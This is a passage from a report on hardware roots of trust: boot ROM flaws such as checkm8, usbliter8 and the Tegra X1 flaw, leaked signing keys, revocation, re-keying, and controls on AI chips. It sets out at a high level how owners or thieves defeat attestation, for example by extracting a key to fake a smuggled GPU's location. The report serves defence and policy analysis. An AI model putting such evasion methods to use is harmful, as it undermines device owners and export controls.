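Intel (2026) responded on 8 April that the work appeared to extend research the company had already addressed, and that the researchers had used flaws from as far back as 2017 on machines in their possession. Those machines lacked the latest updates, and their manufacturers had not locked them down as Intel recommends. The problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and did not affect TDX. Intel advised manufacturers to complete the lockdown, including a feature that blocks old firmware, and customers to install all updates.

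Intel (2022), an older advisory that the company revised the same day, rates the new flaw as medium severity and offers no additional mitigations. The rating reflects the difficulty of the attack, which requires physical access, administrator rights and specialist knowledge. It is reasonable for a laptop owner worried about thieves, but it understates the risk for a remote verifier, because a hostile owner of the machine already has physical access and administrator rights.

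Intel's measures make it harder to read the encrypted root keys from a chip, but they cannot replace the wrapping key, which is built into the circuits, or the root keys, which are stored in the fuses. An owner who wants the keys can leave a vulnerable machine unpatched. Anyone who copied a chip's encrypted keys in 2024, when they were useless, could decrypt them now with the wrapping key, even if the machine has since received every update. New firmware cannot restore trust in the chip's identity either, because the chip derives its later attestation secrets from the same root keys.

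Intel also said it would update its attestation service to refer to the advisory for the affected processors, and later described the first such change as informational. It did not announce plans to revoke any certificates. A verifier can use the advisory or the model identifier to reject the entire processor line, but this also shuts out every honest owner. It cannot reject only the compromised chips, because a copied key produces the same signatures as the original.

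### How verifiers check Nvidia's GPUs

Each data-centre GPU has its own identity key, so Nvidia can revoke one GPU's certificate without affecting the others. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that verifiers query for a certificate's current status, instead of downloading a revocation list. The verifier sends the certificate's identifier and can add a nonce, a random number that the service includes in its signed answer. A matching nonce proves that the answer is new. Without one, a hostile owner could record the answer "good" before a revocation and replay it afterwards. The documentation's sample command omits the nonce and doesn't check the answer's signature, so it is suitable for a quick test but not for a verifier that distrusts the owner.

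Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier can use in its decision. For the certificates behind the driver's reference values, these include the expiry date, the status, whether the nonce matched and the reason for any revocation. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the results contain a warning. A hold is a revocation that the issuer can reverse, much like a suspension on Android's list, so Nvidia can act on a suspicion before it is certain. The verifier has to decide whether to keep accepting the GPU during the hold.

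If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in a GPU's chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revoking a single GPU's certificate affects only that card, but revoking a certificate higher in the chain would affect every GPU below it. Nvidia limits this kind of damage for its switch trays, which carry data between machines, by having a separate issuing authority for each manufacturing facility. It could therefore withdraw trust from one factory's trays without rejecting the others.

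Live checks depend on a connection to Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority can verify GPU evidence at the customer's site, but it still obtains the certificate status from Nvidia. For networks with no internet access, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and certificate statuses on site. The stored status may predate a revocation. That may be acceptable to a company checking its own GPUs, but an outside verifier should query Nvidia directly and require a matching nonce if the GPU's owner also runs the store.

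## Boot ROM flaws and other faults that shipped chips keep

Revocation changes which chips a verifier trusts, but it does not fix the chips. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, no update can remove it either, and the chip will run the flawed code every time it starts.

Makers accept unpatchable flaws in the boot ROM because letting software rewrite it would be worse. In secure boot, each program checks the next one, but nothing checks the first, which is stored in the boot ROM. If software could rewrite that program, an intruder who controlled a phone for a few minutes could install a version that accepts any code, and wiping the phone would not remove it. A maker could allow only signed changes, but some other code would then have to check the signatures. That code would be the real root of trust, and it would have to be unchangeable for the same reason. The drawback, as MITRE notes, is that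 owners may have to replace devices with a flawed root of trust.

Short programs tend to have fewer bugs, so makers have good reason to keep the boot ROM small. But it often has to include a recovery mode for devices whose other software is damaged. In Apple's version, Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, an iPhone waits for a computer to send it software over USB. The boot ROM must therefore handle USB traffic from any connected computer before it has checked any signatures. All three flaws below give an attacker control through a recovery mode.

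### Three flaws

In September 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, of the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, list every iPhone generation from the 4S to the X as affected. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* puts the total at hundreds of millions of devices. Anyone who can connect one of these phones to a computer while the phone is in DFU mode can run their own code on it. According to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, they can also switch on the chip's debugging features and make it decrypt Apple's firmware.

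Trail of Bits, a security company, urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip, in which Apple had fixed the flaw. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (18 June 2026) describes an attack on a different flaw in the A12, the A13 and the related S4 and S5 chips. 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* lists the iPhone XR, XS and 11, several iPads and Apple Watches, and a monitor among the affected devices. The attacker again needs the device in hand and in DFU mode, and this time also needs a small microcontroller board. The A11 is immune because its start-up code handles the USB controller more carefully, and chips from the A14 onward restrict which memory the controller can write to. Every iPhone generation from the 4S to the 11 therefore has one of the two permanent boot ROM flaws.

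The third flaw, disclosed publicly in April 2018, is in the Nvidia Tegra X1, the main chip of the original Nintendo Switch. Someone with the console and a USB cable can take control of the chip before any check has run, early enough to read the console's secret keys. Kate Temkin, one of the researchers who found the flaw, had reported it to Nvidia and Nintendo before the disclosure.

| | checkm8 | usbliter8 | Tegra X1 flaw |
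|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The device, in DFU mode, and a computer | The device, in DFU mode, and a microcontroller board | The console, in recovery mode, and a USB connection |
| What was lost | Apple's control over what the main processor runs | The same | Nintendo's control over what the console runs, and the console's keys |
| What survived | The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and most data behind a passcode | The same, as far as is publicly known | Nintendo's control over its online services |
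| What the maker did | Fixed the A12, and restricted access to data on some older chips through updates | Coordinated the disclosure; chips from the A14 onward were already safe | Corrected newly made consoles, and banned many modified ones from online play |

Paganini (2026) reports in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that Apple had issued no advisory about usbliter8 by the day after publication.

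### How Apple contained checkm8

The Secure Enclave is a small processor on the same chip as the iPhone's main one. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that it has its own boot ROM, protected memory and a secret key unique to the device. Since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave has generated this key itself at the factory, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. The phone needs both this key and the user's passcode to decrypt most of the user's data. An attacker who controls the main processor can submit passcode guesses to the Secure Enclave, but it counts the attempts and enforces delays.

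This second barrier was already useful in 2019. That December, the forensic software company Elcomsoft used checkm8 to add support for locked iPhones to its data extraction tool. AppleInsider reported that the tool could recover some saved passwords, but that almost everything else stayed encrypted until someone entered the passcode.

Police examiners often know the passcode, from the user or another source, and could then use checkm8 to copy the phone's entire contents. Apple could not stop them from running code on the main processor, but it could update the Secure Enclave's software so that the Enclave would not release its keys. Katalov's *iOS 16* (2022), a post on Elcomsoft's blog, describes how Apple did this in two steps.

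The first came with iOS 14, on phones with an A10 or A11 chip. If a phone with a passcode had started in DFU mode, the Secure Enclave disabled the keys to the user's data. An examiner who knew the passcode could get around this by starting the phone normally and removing the passcode in the settings, but this altered the evidence. Researchers later found a flaw in the A10's Secure Enclave that made removing the passcode unnecessary, but they found no such flaw in the A11.

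Apple closed the gap on the A11 with iOS 16 in September 2022. The data now stays locked after a DFU start if the user has set a passcode at any time since setting up the phone, even if it has since been removed. According to Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*, the company was ready to release a tool for these phones when Apple added the change to the final version of iOS 16. Elcomsoft conceded that the often-repeated claim that no software patch could fix checkm8 was wrong for the A11.

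That goes a little too far, because anyone holding an iPhone X can still start unsigned software on it. The barrier also works only if the user has installed iOS 16, and Katalov notes that phones with iOS 15.7 or older remain readable. But more than three years later, Afonin (2025) confirmed in *Exploring iPadOS, tvOS and audioOS 17 and 18 Devices* that Elcomsoft still could not get past the barrier.

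Afonin writes that no other affected chip received similar protection, which seems to conflict with Katalov's account of the A10. Whichever is right, Elcomsoft can read A10 iPads running much newer system software if the examiner has the passcode. For the A8, used in the iPhone 6, the company's tool could recover the passcode on the device itself, according to its announcement *iOS Forensic Toolkit 9.0*. Apple TVs and the HomePod cannot have a passcode, so the Secure Enclave does not require a user secret, and Afonin describes their data as easier to extract.

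Elcomsoft makes money by getting into phones, so its admissions of failure are good evidence that it had no way in. They are weaker evidence that nobody else did, because a competitor with a method for the A11 would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Refusing keys after an untrusted start

Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* describes a hardware safeguard in the A12, a "seed bit" that goes into the calculation of every encryption key alongside the device's secret. The bit is 1 for keys that need the user's passcode and 0 for the rest. If the main processor has entered DFU or recovery mode, the Secure Enclave's boot ROM locks the bit, and no later software can change it. The Secure Enclave should then be unable to calculate the keys to the passcode-protected data, even if someone enters the right passcode.

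This matters for usbliter8 because the attack needs DFU mode, and entering DFU mode triggers the lock. A thief with an iPhone XS can start modified software but should still be unable to read the user's messages. Paradigm Shift says that usbliter8 does not affect the Secure Enclave itself, but warns that the attack opens new ways to target it. An attacker who controls the main processor can send the Secure Enclave requests that Apple's own software never would, and could exploit any bug in how it handles them, such as the kind found in the A10.

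The lock also depends on a second boot ROM, which Apple cannot patch either. The A13 adds a safeguard called the Boot Monitor, which resets the Secure Enclave's processor and hashes its operating system before allowing that system to run. As in Caliptra, certain keys depend on the hash. Apple says it designed this process to remain secure even if the Secure Enclave's boot ROM has a flaw, but no public attack has tested that yet.

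Devices first released since autumn 2020 have another safeguard, a separate storage chip that counts failed passcode attempts. On an iPhone, after about ten attempts, the chip erases the secret needed to unlock the data. Someone with ten guesses at a randomly chosen six-digit passcode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right. Of the devices usbliter8 affects, the ninth-generation iPad of 2021 has this version of the storage chip, but the iPhone 11 does not.

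Apple's iCloud lock makes a stolen phone useless to anyone without the owner's account, but Volvoikar (2026) warns that usbliter8 could help thieves get past it. The Secure Enclave can withhold the keys to data already on the phone, but it is much less able to stop a thief from erasing that data and using the phone with modified software, since that doesn't require the old keys.

### Flaws that are public and flaws that are not

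Someone may exploit a boot ROM flaw for years before the public learns of it. In July 2026 Magnet Forensics, another maker of phone extraction tools, sued Paradigm Shift. 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that usbliter8 is essentially a secret capability that one of the defendants worked on at Magnet between November 2023 and November 2024. If that is true, Magnet knew about the flaw at least 19 months before Paradigm Shift published it. Paradigm Shift normally sells exploits to defence and law enforcement clients, according to the website HackingPassion.

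A judge then ordered the exploit taken offline, as Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* on 27 July. By then the code had been public for more than five weeks, and Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) had released an improved version for the A12 on 15 July. Because a boot ROM flaw can't be patched in existing chips, a copy saved in June 2026 will work for as long as A12 phones are in use, whereas leaked attack code for an ordinary software flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch.

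Restarting the device gives some protection because checkm8 leaves no lasting change in the boot process. At the next normal start, the phone checks Apple's signatures again, and the attacker has to reconnect it to a computer to repeat the exploit. This makes checkm8 a poor way to plant spyware. A traveller who gets a phone back from a border inspection can restart it, although Trail of Bits warns that nobody can detect afterwards whether someone used checkm8 on it.

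Having to repeat the attack after each restart is a minor nuisance for people attacking their own devices. Switch owners can buy a cheap USB plug that repeats it, or fit a small board inside the console that does so at every start. Someone who runs a machine continuously would need to repeat it less often.

### Correcting the ROM with fuses

The maker can correct the boot ROM in chips it has yet to produce, but this is slow and expensive if it has to change the chip's design. A factory uses a set of masks to print the chip's pattern onto silicon, and the ROM's contents are part of that pattern. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 when checkm8 appeared, and that a safe version would have required new masks. It thought Apple was unlikely to make one, because Apple had not released a corrected iPhone 4 after an earlier boot ROM attack in 2010.

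Nvidia's Tegra X1 has a set of fuses reserved for small corrections to the boot ROM. Each correction consists of an address in the ROM and a replacement value. When the chip starts, it loads the corrections into hardware that sits between the ROM and the processor. Whenever the processor fetches from one of the listed addresses, this hardware supplies the replacement instead of the faulty instruction, which remains in the ROM.

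The fuses have room for only a few small corrections, not enough to rewrite a whole USB driver. But many serious flaws are caused by a missing or wrong check, which can be fixed by changing one or two instructions. By the summer of 2018, some new Switch consoles with the same model of chip resisted the attack because the factory had burned a correction into the fuses. In 2019 Nintendo moved to a revised chip.

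The quick response protected most Switches from the original attack. Nintendo had sold just under 20 million consoles by the end of June 2018 and went on to sell more than 150 million, so at most about one in seven has the flaw in a form that the original attack can use, even allowing for older stock that reached buyers later. Those consoles remained vulnerable, and people who wanted to modify a Switch looked for them second-hand by serial number.

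Nvidia could not send the same correction to consoles that customers already had. According to Temkin's disclosure, the chip blocks access to the correction fuses once the manufacturer has burned another fuse that marks the device as finished. Nintendo's updates did burn fuses on customers' consoles, but those were separate fuses used to prevent rollback.

The block exists because anyone who can write corrections can also write new flaws. An attacker with access to these fuses could replace the instruction that rejects a bad signature, and no update could undo the change. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors depended on fuses that stayed writable after manufacture.

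A maker could in principle leave the fuses writable for corrections that it has signed. Honest owners would benefit, since their devices could install a correction before a thief got them. But the program that checks the signature would run after the boot ROM, so an attacker who already controls the boot ROM could replace that program and write their own corrections. Locking the fuses at the factory is therefore a reasonable choice, even though it makes any flaw discovered later permanent.

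Correcting one flaw in a ROM does not protect it from other attacks. By 2020 people were selling chips that took control of the newer Switch models by disturbing the processor's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels later used the same approach on AMD's boot ROM.

### The MSI leak

A chip can have a permanent fault even when its start-up code has no bug. In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into the computer maker MSI, and in May it published stolen files. Among them, the security firm Binarly found private keys for signing firmware updates for 57 products and private Intel Boot Guard keys that affected 116 products.

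Boot Guard is Intel's version of secure boot for the firmware of a PC. It works in steps:

1. Code signed by Intel reads a hash from the fuses and uses it to check the computer maker's main public key.
2. The main key verifies a short document, called the key manifest, which names a second key.
3. The second key verifies another document, which contains the hash of the first part of the firmware.
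4. If the firmware matches that hash, the PC starts it.

The computer maker, not Intel, creates both keys and burns the hash into the fuses at the end of production. After the leak, Intel correctly stressed that its own signing keys had not been stolen, but that did not help owners of the affected PCs. Someone with the leaked keys can sign malicious firmware, and Boot Guard, working as Intel designed it, will accept the firmware as MSI's.

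MSI could recover from part of the leak. The key that checks firmware updates is stored in the firmware, so a new release can replace it. If only the second Boot Guard key had leaked, MSI could have used its main key to sign a manifest naming a replacement, though PCs would also have needed rollback protection against the old manifest. But Binarly reported leaked keys from both levels, and nobody can rewrite the hash of the main key in the fuses. A chip would need spare key slots, like Caliptra's, to recover from a leaked main key.

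To use the leak against an MSI laptop, an attacker still has to get forged firmware into its flash memory. That takes physical access or control of the operating system, plus a way past the write protection. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website, which helps against fake updates but not against an attacker with physical access. A company that checks its computers' firmware measurements could still notice the forgery, but usually nobody checks them on a home PC.

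Some owners would welcome the leak. Boot Guard prevents people from replacing the firmware on their own computers with an open-source alternative, and the leaked keys make that possible on the affected models. The same keys can also help an intruder hide in the firmware.

### Thieves and owners

A phone's rightful owner and its maker both want the phone to stay secure. The owner sets a passcode, installs updates that limit the damage and keeps the phone out of strangers' hands. The main risk from usbliter8 is therefore to seized, stolen or unattended devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. Most affected phones will never be in that position, and a worried owner can buy a newer one. Paganini advises organisations with sensitive work to replace affected devices and control who has access to them in the meantime.

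The Switch's boot ROM protected Nintendo and game publishers against the console's owner, who might want the attack to work. Telling owners about a flaw reduces the danger when the protection is meant to stop thieves, but when it is meant to restrict the owners themselves, they can use the information to choose a vulnerable console.

Apple's main defence also works less well against an owner. The Secure Enclave protects data from a thief because the thief lacks the passcode or, on newer chips, because the Enclave withholds the keys after an untrusted start. The owner knows the passcode and can start the phone normally to read the data. A separate security processor can restrain an owner only if it holds something the owner needs and cannot get elsewhere, and releases it only when the approved software is running.

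In late 2018, Nintendo released a Switch update that moved part of the key calculation for new system software to another security processor on the Tegra X1, one that the boot ROM flaw did not let attackers control directly. Hackers found ways around it within months. Nintendo had more success banning hacked consoles from online play, because it controls the servers they connect to and the USB exploit works only on the console. A banned console can still run any game that does not need those servers.

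## Giving hardware new keys or replacing it

If an attacker has copied a chip's secrets, a patch alone does not restore trust in the chip. The chip needs a new secret that the attacker has never seen, or the hardware has to be replaced. Whether the chip can be given a new secret depends on what the maker built into it years earlier.

### What the maker has to build in

NIST's 2018 guideline SP 800-193 recommends that computers be able to protect their firmware from attack, detect damage to it and recover from that damage. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification of that root of trust, lists which of the guideline's requirements the design meets. One is that only an authenticated update may change the keys a device trusts, unless someone is physically present. Caliptra meets this requirement with the spare signing keys described earlier, which the maker can retire one at a time.

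Caliptra can install some updates while the machine is running, but changing the signing key requires a full restart. The maker has to provision every spare key in advance, as Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* points out, and the spares are useless if one intruder can steal them all. MSI lost Boot Guard keys from both levels of the key hierarchy in the same break-in.

Caliptra can also require the machine's owner to sign every firmware release, with a hash of the owner's keys stored in the fuses. Someone who steals the maker's key then still cannot install firmware on a cloud provider's servers, but this gives no protection when the owner is the attacker.

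A second signature algorithm protects against a weakness in the first one's mathematics or code. Caliptra's firmware carries both an ordinary elliptic-curve signature and one designed to resist quantum computers. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a similar pairing in another open root of trust. One of its two algorithms uses P-256, a curve that Chrome will soon warn about in certificate authorities' keys. If P-256 failed, a chip that required both signatures would still reject forged firmware, but it would accept anything signed by a thief who had copied both private keys.

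A buyer can renew a Caliptra chip's own identity by filling a slot in the spare fuses described earlier with random bits. After a restart, the chip derives a new key pair from the factory secret and the new bits. There are two slots of 16 bytes each, so an owner can renew the identity at most twice. Someone who buys the chip second-hand may find both slots used, in which case the chip still works but nobody can renew its identity again. Caliptra offers no general service for revoking these new identities, so owners have to keep their own list of the ones they accept.

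Another approach is to put the root of trust in a separate chip on the circuit board. If that chip is flawed, a technician can replace it and keep the expensive processor. But the chip's wires are exposed. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass such a chip's checks by placing a device on the connection to the firmware's storage. Partly for this reason, Caliptra is built into the main chip, so a technician can't replace it separately.

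The last feature is a protected recovery image, a good copy of the firmware that an intruder in the main system cannot alter. When Caliptra finds a bad signature at start-up, it alerts the rest of the chip so that recovery can begin. Early versions left the recovery itself to other hardware. Version 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance released in July 2025, added a subsystem that can carry it out. But according to the specification, someone with physical access can "trivially nullify" any update or recovery function, wherever the maker puts it.

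| Feature | Break it can repair | Break it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Spare signing keys | A leak of the signing key in use | A leak of all the keys, or a flaw in the boot ROM |
| Secrets added in the field | Theft of the factory secret before delivery | Theft of the added secret |
| Second signature algorithm | A weakness in one algorithm | Theft of the private keys for both |
| Separate security chip | A flaw or leaked secret in that chip | A flaw in the main processor |
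| Protected recovery image | Damaged or malicious firmware | Copied keys, or a flaw in the boot ROM |

Apart from the fuse-based corrections discussed earlier, the only way to fix a boot ROM flaw is to replace the chip. MITRE's *CWE-1326* recommends both that makers lock the root of trust against any rewriting and that ROMs accept authenticated patches in the field, two aims that are hard to reconcile.

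### Re-keying an Intel server

Intel's Xeon servers can get new platform keys without new hardware. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX machines, describes the process:

1. The operator turns on a setting called SGX Factory Reset in the firmware's setup menu and restarts the machine.
2. The processors in the machine agree on new shared platform keys.
3. The firmware puts these keys in a file called the platform manifest, encrypted so that only Intel's registration server can read them.
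4. The operator sends the manifest to Intel, from another computer if the server has no internet access.
5. Intel's server checks that the manifest comes from genuine processors and issues a certificate for the machine's certification key.

A machine needs the same registration when it first starts, when someone adds or swaps a processor, and after any TCB recovery that affects platform firmware other than the TDX module. Once Intel's retrieval tool has read the manifest, the firmware stops providing it, so an operator who loses the file has to reset the keys again. For machines that still count as out of date after a recovery, Intel's *Encountered Error* (2023) advises installing the newest firmware and then doing a factory reset.

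Intel's older EPID scheme needed less work from the owner. According to Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow*, software on the PC obtained a new key from Intel automatically after a security update, which suited home users.

New keys don't help if flawed firmware is running when the chip creates them. Caliptra helps owners check for this by reporting the chip's first and current firmware versions, along with a running hash of every version since the last full restart. Suppose a chip starts with version A, then moves without a restart to the flawed version B and on to the repaired version C. Without the hash, it would look the same as a chip that went straight from A to C. Version B can add to the hash but cannot erase its own entry, so a verifier can see that B ran and ask for a restart before trusting any new key.

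A reset also doesn't cancel the old key, so Intel still has to revoke it. Intel needs to keep a record of which processors it has rejected. Otherwise an owner whose key Intel revoked for cheating could reset the machine and register it as a new one.

### Making sure the genuine chip gets the key

A chip can request a certificate for a new public key by signing the request with its old key. If an attacker has copied the old key, the issuer cannot tell from the signature whether the request came from the chip or the attacker. The attacker could obtain a certificate for their own key, while the real chip is locked out.

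Caliptra's designers assume that a thief may already have the factory secret, so they conclude that the factory identity's signature cannot be the only reason to trust a new key. The owner also needs to register the chip in a way that a remote attacker cannot interfere with. After that, the owner should reject any other new identity signed with the factory key unless the device goes through registration again.

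One such way is to send an inspector to connect to the machine directly, have it create a new key and record the public half on the spot, so that an attacker elsewhere cannot substitute another. The inspector still has to know that the chip is genuine and running good firmware. At 20 minutes a chip, 10,000 chips would take about 3,300 hours, roughly two years' work for one person. If the owner is under suspicion, the inspector also has to work for someone other than the owner, and the owner can start attacking the new key as soon as the inspector leaves.

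The maker can test a returned chip more thoroughly, using equipment and records that nobody else has, and can replace it if it has no room for new secrets. But the owner loses the use of the chip for days or weeks, and other people handle it meanwhile. CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra's added secrets do not protect against someone who reads the fuses of a returned device after the owner has filled them. A chip that comes back from repair may therefore need another secret, and it has only two slots.

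The cheapest method is to rely on a secret that the attacker never reached. If the chip and the issuer share a second key, the chip can use it to vouch for the replacement over the internet, and the issuer can process thousands of chips a day. Intel's registration seems to work this way, since something older in the processor has to show that the new platform keys are genuine. The method is safe only if the issuer is right about what the attacker took. If the attacker has the root secret from which the chip derives the others, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan, no such second key is left.

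### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia replaced the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards, most of them over the internet. Estonians use the card's chip to log in to banks and government services and to sign documents with legal force. The chips, made by Infineon, used RSA, a cryptographic system that is secure only if nobody can find the two secret prime numbers behind a public key. A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that Infineon's software chose these primes in too regular a pattern. Anyone with a card's public key could work out its private key. The team estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for keys of the length Estonia used.

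Estonia learned of the flaw on 30 August 2017. It affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government told the public within a week and closed the directory where anyone could look up the cards' public keys. It let people keep using the cards while engineers prepared a replacement. The chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect, and the country already had a system for updating cards online.

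Online renewal opened to the public at the end of October. On the night of 3 November, 65 days after the warning, Estonia suspended the certificates of every affected card that had not been renewed. The rush overloaded the renewal system, so officials gave priority to doctors and others who needed the card for their work. Holders had until 31 March 2018 to renew, which brought the whole recovery to seven months. By then they had renewed close to 500,000 cards, about two-thirds of the total, and officials put the share above 90% among cards that people regularly used online.

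Remote renewal worked because each card also shared management keys with the issuer, and these were of a different type that the flaw had not exposed. The renewal server used them to open a protected channel to the card, had the card create new elliptic-curve keys and loaded the new certificates. Someone who had calculated a card's RSA key could not have impersonated the card in that channel.

Estonia was lucky in other respects too. An attacker had to break each card's key separately, at $20,000 apiece, so breaking all of them would have cost $15 billion. The holders also wanted the repair, since they lost access to online services without it. However, the new keys do not protect files encrypted to the old keys, because anyone who has kept such a file can still pay to break the old key and read it.

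### Security tokens that cannot be updated

The same Infineon flaw affected the YubiKey 4, a small USB device that people use to log in and to sign or decrypt data. Its maker, Yubico, does not allow firmware updates, so that malware cannot tamper with the device. Owners could avoid the flaw by creating RSA keys on a computer and copying them to the YubiKey, or by using elliptic-curve keys. Owners who wanted to create RSA keys safely on the YubiKey itself needed a new device, and Yubico offered free replacements. They then had to register the new YubiKey with each service and remove the old one.

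In 2024 the security company NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code as well. An attacker with physical access to a token that used this code and about $11,000 of equipment could extract the token's private key. Yubico had by then moved new tokens to its own code, but YubiKey 5 tokens with older firmware have the flaw permanently. A fallback algorithm is less useful if its code comes from the same supplier as the original algorithm's.

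Refusing all updates is defensible for a token that costs a few dozen dollars, because owners can quickly replace it and discard the old one, but it would be a poor choice for a chip that costs thousands.

### Replacing the 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates was far larger, although no attacker had stolen the keys. Windows PCs have all carried the same set of Microsoft certificates from 2011 since Windows introduced Secure Boot. Microsoft explains that these belong to a hierarchy. The platform key is at the top and normally belongs to the PC's manufacturer. Microsoft and some manufacturers hold the key exchange keys, which are below it. Anyone with a key exchange key can change the PC's list of accepted signers and its list of blocked programs and signers.

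Three of the old certificates expired in 2026: Microsoft's key exchange certificate on 24 June, the one for other companies' boot loaders on 27 June and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft could add new signers to the list on its own, using the old key exchange key. But only the manufacturer can authorise a change at the root level, so the replacement required cooperation from PC makers around the world.

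Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 and included them in Windows updates from May 2025, though at first PCs did not install them automatically. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had them. Microsoft was cautious about updating older PCs because a mistake could stop a PC from starting. Its *Secure Boot certificate updates for Windows 365* (2026) says that automatic installation begins once diagnostic data shows the update has worked on similar hardware. The first group of these older PCs began installing the certificates automatically in January 2026, five months before the deadline.

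That method doesn't reach every PC. Companies that send Microsoft no diagnostic data have to update their own machines, and PCs with unsupported versions of Windows or with Secure Boot turned off get no update. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) calls the automatic updates "an assist, not a guarantee". It also warns that if someone resets a PC's firmware to its factory settings after the switch, the PC may lose the new certificate and fail to start Windows until the owner restores the certificate from a USB drive.

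Microsoft says the vast majority of PCs received the certificates automatically. The rest ran into firmware problems. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) describes virtual machines in its own cloud, Azure, whose firmware returned an error when Windows tried to install the new key exchange key. On 29 June, five days after the first certificate expired, Microsoft published advice for owners of PCs it could not update. Some of these PCs were on hold until a known fault was fixed, and others were blocked altogether, in some cases because the manufacturer no longer supported the model.

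The holds continued in July, when Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported that Microsoft had suspended the rollout on some Windows 11 PCs because of incompatible firmware. Older devices that no longer get updates from their manufacturer may never be able to install the latest certificate, according to Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026).

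Windows can still install the new certificates on a PC that missed the deadline, but only if the PC can reach Microsoft's update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates used for that connection expire in May and June 2027. Some outdated machines will need an administrator's help before then to stay connected.

All this took three years from the creation of the new certificates, even though the deadline had been known since 2011, manufacturers were willing, and Microsoft could still safely use the old keys to introduce the new ones. If the old keys had leaked, Microsoft could not have used them safely. A thief with the key exchange key could have signed changes to the lists that PCs would have accepted as Microsoft's, and PCs no longer supported by their manufacturers would have kept accepting them.

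## Which AI chip controls can be restored after a break

Nearly everyone involved wanted Microsoft's certificate replacement to succeed, but an on-chip control may have to be restored on a machine whose owner prefers it broken. Whether that is possible depends largely on what the chip still needs from outside. If a chip stops computing without a fresh licence, the issuer can demand a repair at each renewal. A chip that only reports what it is doing keeps computing even if nobody believes the report, so a verifier can put pressure on the owner only by withholding something else, such as the right to buy more chips.

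*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of control for AI chips: proof of location, licences that a chip needs to run, checks on how many chips are linked together, and verifiable records of training. A broken root of trust affects each control differently.

### Location reports

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it with its attestation key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from within 500 kilometres. Over fibre, a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up,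 and real networks add further delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

The timing shows only where the key is. An owner who has extracted the key can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and run the GPU in Beijing, making a smuggled chip pass for a legal one. If the verifier finds out and revokes the key, the GPU keeps working. The owner loses only what depends on passing verification, such as permission to buy more GPUs or the maker's support. That is a serious loss for a cloud company that expands every year, but not for a smuggler's customer who already has enough chips.

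After a firmware fix, inspectors can choose which sites to visit by looking for chips that still report the old version or have stopped reporting. A missing report is weak evidence by itself, because GPUs fail and owners store or scrap them. If attackers can extract the root secret from any chip of a given model, location reports from that model are unreliable and inspectors have to check the machines in person.

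### Expiring licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a stricter control: a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date. It could also require a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, "users would have no choice but to update", according to CNAS.

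That is true only while the module works. An owner who bypasses it has full use of the chip, even if the issuer refuses to renew the licence. Makers seldom design commercial chips to resist such an owner, so CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates as an extra precaution on exported chips. It would then add casings that reveal tampering, for places where inspectors can visit, and only later rely on chips that resist tampering without inspection.

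Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* how a licence could force a firmware update. Each licence states the lowest firmware version that the issuer accepts. A small processor attached to the AI chip stops the chip if the licence has expired or if the processor's own firmware is older than that version. The licence can arrive by any channel, even on a storage device carried to the machine, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

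### One flaw, two outcomes

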